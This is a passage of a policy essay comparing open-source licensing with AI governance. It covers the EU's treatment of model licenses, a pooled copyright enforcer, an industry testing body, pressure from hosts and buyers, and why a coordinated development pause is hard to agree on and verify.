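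In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission limited this reward by excluding licenses that allow only research or noncommercial use, set conditions based on the number of users, or require a separate commercial license for certain uses. Meta's user threshold therefore disqualifies Llama's license, and Amazon's revenue condition probably disqualifies Ergo's.

The Commission was more lenient about safety. A license can still qualify if it restricts uses that seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate. A narrow ban on developing biological weapons would probably pass. OpenRAIL-M is harder to judge because it also prohibits uses that are often harmless, such as medical advice.

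This kind of reward influences developers when they choose a license, so nobody has to look for violators later. Funders' open-access mandates influenced scientists at the same point. But the EU's exemption mostly encourages developers to drop license conditions. It doesn't help developers of the most capable open models, who have to do the paperwork whichever license they choose.

### One enforcer for many owners

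*Leveraging IP for AI governance*, a 2023 article in *Science* by Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner, proposed a way to enforce ethical terms when individual owners don't. Developers would release models and datasets under a copyleft license with rules for ethical use. They would all assign their enforcement rights to one trusted organization. The organization could sue violators, much as companies that buy up patents do, and be lenient with people who report their own mistakes.

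Pooling claims can make a lawsuit worthwhile when one company has violated many licenses. Suppose 20 owners each have a claim with an expected value of $50,000 against the same company, and a lawsuit costs $200,000. None of them would sue alone. One organization with all 20 claims could spend perhaps $400,000 on a joint case with an expected value of $1 million. A permanent organization would also gain experience, and violators would have reason to believe its threats to sue.

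The plan depends on the same uncertain copyright as every other model license, and a single defeat on that point could ruin the whole pool. In the US, the Ninth Circuit also held in 2005 that someone who owns only the right to sue, and no part of the copyright, can't bring an infringement case. Developers would therefore have to transfer some ownership of the copyright, as many contributors to GNU programs do when they assign their copyrights to the Free Software Foundation. They would also need protection against an enforcer who turns the pool into a business, as Patrick McHardy did with his claims.

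According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry organization that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested in July 2026 that it resemble FINRA, the private organization that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and expulsion is a severe penalty because federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to belong. Without a similar law, an AI company that disliked its test results could leave the organization and release the model anyway.

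### Hosts and buyers

Private companies can exclude violators without waiting for a law. A website that hosts models can reject an upload that lacks the required terms, and a cloud company can refuse to run a model whose developer has skipped an audit. Buyers can require the audit in their contracts, which also gives them a right to complain if the developer doesn't complete it.

Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year and keeps 40% of it, or $800 million, as profit. Outside audits would cost $50 million. If buyers who provide more than 6.25% of the revenue would boycott the developer unless it agrees to audits, it loses less by agreeing. A few banks and hospital groups might be enough. But if buyers demanded that the developer hold back its best model for a few months, at a cost of $1 billion in profit, it would lose less by refusing, even if every customer boycotted it for a year.

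Buyers can also press developers to loosen their rules, as the Defense Department did when it demanded that Anthropic remove its limits. Hosts have mixed interests too, since they earn money from traffic. Models that one site bans often reappear on another, so excluding violators works best when there are few alternatives. There are fewer alternatives to the cloud companies with enough chips to run the largest models than to websites that store files.

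### A few rivals and an expensive promise

Millions of people adopted licenses without having to coordinate. A BY-SA license works for one photographer even if every other photographer refuses to use it, whereas a pause in AI development is worth much less if only one company observes it. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a company that slows down loses ground to competitors that don't, so commercial pressure gradually weakens such promises.

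The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all expressed support for the option of a pause, but only if other leading companies, including those in China, stop at the same time and under verifiable terms. If six companies each had an 80% chance of agreeing, and decided independently, the chance of all six agreeing would be 0.8⁶, or 26%. For twelve companies it would be 7%. Copyleft avoids this problem because its duties don't depend on what competitors do.

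The small number of companies also has advantages. Their decisions aren't really independent, since each watches the others, and their leaders can meet in one room. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. A movement of photographers could not have acted so fast. But an agreement among competitors to delay their products may violate antitrust law, a problem that people who merely use the same license have never faced.

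It is also harder to check whether a company keeps such an agreement. Outsiders could count missing license notices in public repositories, but training happens on private computers. A company could announce a pause and continue the work under another name, and its competitors would have to rely on auditors, employees who speak up, or indirect signs such as electricity use.

The largest difference between open licenses and voluntary AI commitments is how much a company may have to give up to comply. Publishing a safety framework or obeying robots.txt takes about as little sacrifice as complying with most open licenses, so licensing experience is a reasonable guide to how a company will treat such promises. It is a poor guide to whether the company will hold back a finished model while a competitor releases one, because hardly anyone has ever had to give up that much to comply with an open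 license.
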